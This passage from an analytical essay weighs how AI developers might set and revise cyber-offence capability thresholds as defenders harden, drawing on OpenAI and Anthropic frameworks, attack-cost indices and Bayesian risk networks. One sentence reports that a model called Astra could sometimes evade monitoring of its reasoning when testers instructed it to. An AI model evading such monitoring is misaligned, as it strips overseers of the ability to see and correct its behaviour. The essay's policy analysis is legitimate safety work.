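The result changes again if attackers already have another model. Suppose anyone can download a model with an ability of 7. If the weak organisations have stayed the same, attackers can already break into all 900, so releasing the model at 8 exposes no more. If everyone has hardened, attackers can't break into any organisation with the model at 7, and releasing the model at 8 exposes 500. This developer's decision therefore matters more in the second case, even though fewer organisations end up exposed.

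Counting organisations also leaves out how much harm each breach causes. Suppose a breach does 50 units of harm at a leader, 5 at an organisation in the middle group and 1 at a weak organisation. The model that can break into 90% of organisations could cause only a third of the possible harm. That share rises if some weak organisations are important. If 20 of the 500 weak ones are water companies, and a breach at each does 200 units of harm, the same model could cause 56%. Even the original model, at 4, could have caused 39%.

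### Keeping a dated baseline

A developer could keep its threshold tied to the systems of a stated date, such as April 2025. It would then hold every later model to the same standard and could not excuse a dangerous one by arguing that targets had improved. The extra caution is also less wasteful than the example suggests. When everyone hardens by 5, the number of exposed organisations stays at 500 only because of that hardening. The new model could have broken into all 1,000 as they were at the start.

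The main problem is that a fixed threshold eventually stops distinguishing between models. Once one model passes it, nearly every later model will too, however well the world has hardened. This can happen quickly. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical threshold "extremely high" in 2025, and Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

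Anthropic has faced a similar question about AI research. Its threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic considered whether a model would have reached the threshold if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. It decided that the model would not have, because progress might continue at that rate for as long as the two effects offset each other.

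The same reasoning is weaker for hacking. It implies that a stronger hacking model would not count as more dangerous if everyone's defences had improved by as much. But AI progress has one overall rate, whereas hardening at a bank does not protect a furniture shop from a stronger model. Defences would have to improve as much as the model's abilities in each group of organisations.

### Restating "hardened" at set intervals

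A developer could instead publish a new definition of "hardened" every year, specifying the products, versions, settings and monitoring. Its tests would then cover systems that attackers actually face. This would fit the Frontier Model Forum's advice to update threat models as the balance between attackers and defenders changes.

If each new definition describes the leaders, however, the threshold will miss the 900 exposed organisations in the example. A threshold that follows the middle group works better. It would start at 5, which the model at 4 does not reach. The model at 8 would reach it if the middle group had moved to 6, but not if it had moved to 10. Meta's "typical" standard is closer to this approach. Even a threshold based on the middle group, though, could leave a model below it that can break into every weak organisation.

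A yearly revision may also be too slow. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold between yearly revisions.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a more systematic way to update the targets and compares the task to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods and change its contents as people's shopping habits change. Rodriguez and colleagues track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, which they would also update. To choose the attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical attack chains, which are sequences of steps from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal.

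For each step, they ask how much time, labour and expertise it takes and how easily an attacker can repeat it at scale. They then look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back most, and test whether AI makes those steps easier. Suppose an attack on the furniture shop takes a person 2 hours of reconnaissance, 150 hours to find a flaw, 40 hours to build an exploit and 8 hours to steal the data. A model that does the reconnaissance instantly saves 1% of the 200 hours. A model that finds a flaw in 10 hours cuts the total to 60 hours. If the software firm then removes the easier flaws and the same model needs 100 hours to find one, the total rises to 150 hours.

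This approach suits a changing target because it measures hardness directly in time, money and skill. It also covers more than software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues found that earlier tests paid too little attention to how AI could help attackers avoid detection and keep their access.

A single index of attack costs can still hide uneven hardening. Suppose the cost of attacking a shop falls from $1,000 to $200, while the cost of attacking a bank rises from $100,000 to $150,000. The total cost of attacking both rises by 49%, which suggests that targets have become harder. But an index that gives the two changes equal weight falls by 15%, because the shop attack now costs 0.2 times as much as before and the bank attack 1.5 times as much, an average of 0.85. A developer should therefore publish the cost of each type of attack as well as any total.

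Changing what is in the basket may change its cost even if prices stay the same. Statisticians therefore price the old and new baskets in the same period. A developer could similarly test one model against both the old and new definitions of "hardened" on the same date, to show readers how much the new definition changed the result.

### Using several levels of hardness

If thresholds had separate levels for weak, ordinary and very well-protected organisations, a developer wouldn't have to choose one group to represent the others. In the example where the weak organisations stay the same, the developer would report that the model can break into weak and ordinary organisations but not very well-protected ones. In the example where everyone hardens, it would report that the model can break into only the weak ones. Each result could call for different safeguards.

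Jackson and colleagues favour a related approach, in which developers divide a threshold into parts, monitor them together and link each part to several possible attacks. A developer then doesn't have to guess exactly which attack will matter most.

OpenAI already distinguishes two levels of protection, "reasonably hardened" and "hardened". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats both phrases in its upper tiers for cyber offence. But these tiers also differ in the type of attack, since the higher tier requires new exploits or novel strategies. No separate tier covers a model that can carry out familiar attacks on thousands of poorly protected firms.

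The level of harm a framework covers also affects which targets matter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while OpenAI's governance framework includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Hiscox found an average cost of about $52,000 per attack, so an automated campaign against some 19,000 firms would cost about $1 billion. Losses on that scale could qualify under the governance framework only if OpenAI treats the campaign as one incident rather than 19,000.

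Each level needs its own definition, which can become outdated or ambiguous. Most new models will reach the lowest level, which may make it seem useless, but this isn't a serious defect if its safeguards are ones every capable model should have anyway. Having more levels also gives a developer more boundaries to argue over when a model comes close to one.

### Estimating who is exposed

The most direct policy would be to estimate what share of targets a model exposes, weighted by the harm each breach would cause. This would distinguish the two outcomes in the example and account for the weak water companies. It would require much more information than testing a model on a few targets, and some of it will be uncertain.

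Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this kind of problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as a model's ability and the quality of a target's defences, with arrows showing which affect which. Every possible value of a quantity has a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others that depend on it.

A small network might contain three variables: whether a model can exploit a certain kind of software, whether a target installs patches in time, and whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the chances of success are as follows.

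| | Target patches late | Target patches in time |
|---|---|---|
| Model can exploit the software | 50% | 10% |
| Model cannot | 10% | 2% |

Experts initially think there is a 60% chance that the model can exploit the software, and that 40% of targets patch in time. The overall chance that an attack succeeds is then

0.6 × (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%) + 0.4 × (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%),

or about 23%. New tests then make the experts 95% sure that the model can exploit the software, which raises the chance of success to 33%. If a survey later finds that 70% of targets patch in time, it falls to 21%. Evidence about attackers and defenders thus enters the same calculation.

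The network also gives the probability of a cause once the outcome is known. With the experts' pre-survey estimate that 60% of targets patched late, the chance that a successfully attacked target had patched late would be 88%.

Separating targets by type of organisation can reveal a higher risk to one group that the average hides. Suppose half the targets are large organisations, 95% of which patch in time, and half are small ones, 45% of which do. The average patching rate is still 70% and an attack's overall chance of success is still 21%, but that chance is 12% against large organisations and 31% against small ones. If the developer would tolerate a chance of at most 30%, the average would be within the limit even though the figure for small organisations exceeded it. Multiplying each group's figure by the harm from a breach would give the weighted estimate.

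Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest combining them with expert judgement by counting an expert's estimate as a set number of observations. Suppose experts estimate that 40% of organisations patch in time, and that estimate counts as ten observations. If a survey then finds that 63 of 90 organisations do so, the combined estimate is (4 + 63) ÷ 100, or 67%. Researchers have used similar networks for rare events such as ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants.

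However, the results depend on how accurate the probabilities and the structure of the network are. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, experts disagree, and industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand. Simple networks can also leave out partial successes, and someone has to keep revising the structure as attacks change. Their detailed example concerns phishing, so modeling break-ins to hardened systems would take much new work.

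A developer could also get a convenient result by changing an assumption about patching instead of the threshold. In the small network, raising the share that patches in time from 40% to 70% moves the result from above a 30% limit to well below it. The developer would need to publish its assumptions and check the network's predictions against later attacks.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't determine how much risk is too much. Jackson and colleagues treat that as a choice for society, which the people at risk have little power to influence. They point out that the people who control a technology are often not the people it endangers, and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. For example, a furniture shop whose patching habits enter the calculation has no say in whether a 31% chance of a break-in is acceptable.

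### Keeping the trigger but adjusting the safeguards

A developer could leave the capability threshold unchanged and consider defences only when choosing safeguards. The model at 8 would then trigger a full review in both outcomes, because the threshold would not depend on anyone's estimate of how secure the world had become. If everyone had hardened, the developer might release the model with lighter restrictions. If the weak organisations hadn't, it might give defenders access before other users.

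OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already separates the two decisions. After a model reaches a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group considers the ways it could cause severe harm, the strength of its safeguards and the risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

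These conditions could also apply when a developer relaxes safeguards because targets have hardened. The developer would have to announce the change publicly and show that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, including the risk to organisations that haven't hardened their systems. OpenAI has no specific rule for this, although its threat models could account for better defences.

A related Anthropic rule applies when the risk from the whole industry is high and a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must then both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can approve it.

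The drawback of a fixed trigger is that the most important judgement moves to the choice of safeguards, which outsiders may find harder to check than whether a model broke into a browser. OpenAI, for example, concluded that its safeguards for Astra sufficiently reduced the risk. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used separate detection systems and limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning when testers told it to.

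Even so, combining a fixed trigger with a harm-weighted estimate has a major advantage over raising the threshold. It still takes evidence about defences into account, but a developer that overestimates how much targets have hardened will at least have carried out the review and put some safeguards in place. With a raised threshold, the same mistake could mean that the review never happens.

### Counting what defenders gain

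Developers also have to decide how to count a model's benefits to defenders. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to weigh these benefits but gives no method. Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI's guidelines for the High level call for contributions to better defensive policies and tools, but the capability threshold doesn't subtract those benefits from a model's ability to attack.

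That separation makes sense because a model that can break into a hospital can do so whether or not it also helps a bank defend itself. Benefits matter more in deciding who should have access. For example, a developer could give a model to software makers and security teams while restricting it for everyone else.

A developer can easily count the same benefit twice. Suppose it releases a model partly because defenders will use it to fix flaws, then raises its threshold a year later because targets have become harder to attack. If the first model caused the hardening, the developer has used the same benefit to justify both releasing that model and scrutinizing the next one less. To avoid this, the developer could record how much hardening it expected when it released the first model, and count only hardening beyond that amount when it considers raising the threshold.

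Adding up benefits and harms also hides who receives them. A model might save leading banks a lot of money while exposing small firms to more attacks. The total could be positive even though most organisations were worse off.

### Who may change a threshold

Under both OpenAI's governance framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the people who propose changes work for the company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
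|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change | Safety Advisory Group, senior staff in safety, security, compliance and law, and executives | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight | Legal staff manage the process; a board committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland receive material changes | Board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Publication | Material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days after the update | New version by the day it takes effect, with a list of differences |
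| Yearly check | OpenAI assesses whether the framework is still adequate | Outside reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |

In its yearly assessment, OpenAI considers changes in models, safeguards, laws, incidents and industry standards. The list doesn't explicitly include better-protected targets, though they could fall under industry standards. Neither company requires an outside body to agree before it raises a threshold.

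Company staff know the most about their models, but they also have the most to gain from a higher threshold. They are most tempted to raise it when a model is about to reach it, because a change could then avoid months of delay. They also have the best evidence at that point that the old wording was poor, so it can be hard to tell whether a change is a sincere correction or a way to avoid the delay.

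A small change to Anthropic's policy in 2024 had this ambiguity. Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months in its next policy, explaining that the shorter interval encouraged rushed testing and that the extra three days had allowed better work. That explanation is reasonable, but a company that only wanted an easier deadline could have given the same one.

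The February 2026 rewrite was more important. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced the old system of thresholds and mandatory safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that pausing alone could leave the world less safe if less careful competitors carried on.

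An Anthropic insider, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors made no similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a company can follow its written rules for revision and still disappoint people who expected the threshold to bind it when keeping to it became difficult. Outsiders might suspect from the timing that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid a threshold, but the timing doesn't prove it.

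OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence that a company can resist the temptation to raise a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. When it suspected that Astra had reached it, OpenAI rated the model under the old wording rather than raising the threshold first, and the changes it described in August mostly added monitoring and security. The new wording it has promised will be a stronger test, because OpenAI will write it knowing what its strongest models can do.

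It is also unclear how much influence OpenAI's safety specialists will have on that wording. The head of preparedness is one of the people who can propose changes to the governance framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team remains.

Published reasons would make such changes easier to judge. Jackson and colleagues note that an early version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Under the governance framework, OpenAI would have to explain a material change of that kind, but could do so up to 30 days after making it.

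### Evidence and timing

A developer that wants to raise a threshold should have to show that the relevant targets are harder to attack. Matched tests of old and new models on old and new systems would be strong evidence of this for the products tested. The tests would have to include the software, equipment and monitoring of weak organisations, since tests of the latest browser reveal little about a hospital's old server. Surveys of patching and detection could then show how many organisations have systems like each one tested.

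OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as reaching a threshold when it could not rule this out. The same caution would suit revisions. A developer that couldn't tell whether weak organisations had hardened would leave the threshold where it was. Lowering a threshold needs less proof than raising one, because wrongly lowering it would usually cause delay and expense, while wrongly raising it could expose thousands of organisations to attack.

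The timing of a revision can remove much of the conflict of interest. A developer could announce a higher threshold before it starts testing its next model, and apply it only to models that begin development after the announcement. For the first year, it could also publish whether each model would have reached the old threshold. Under these rules, a developer would gain nothing by raising a threshold to release a particular model, but would lose little if it had good reasons for the change. Lower thresholds could take effect immediately.

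An outside body would be better placed than a developer to judge whether targets had hardened, and could apply one definition to every company. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards organisations could do some of this work in the meantime. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and says they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. These rules would also suit people who review a threshold.

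Such a body would also need people who know how ordinary organisations protect themselves, because experts in AI models may not know how often a water company installs patches. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the outside reviews it has in mind, and it calls its own arrangement an experiment.
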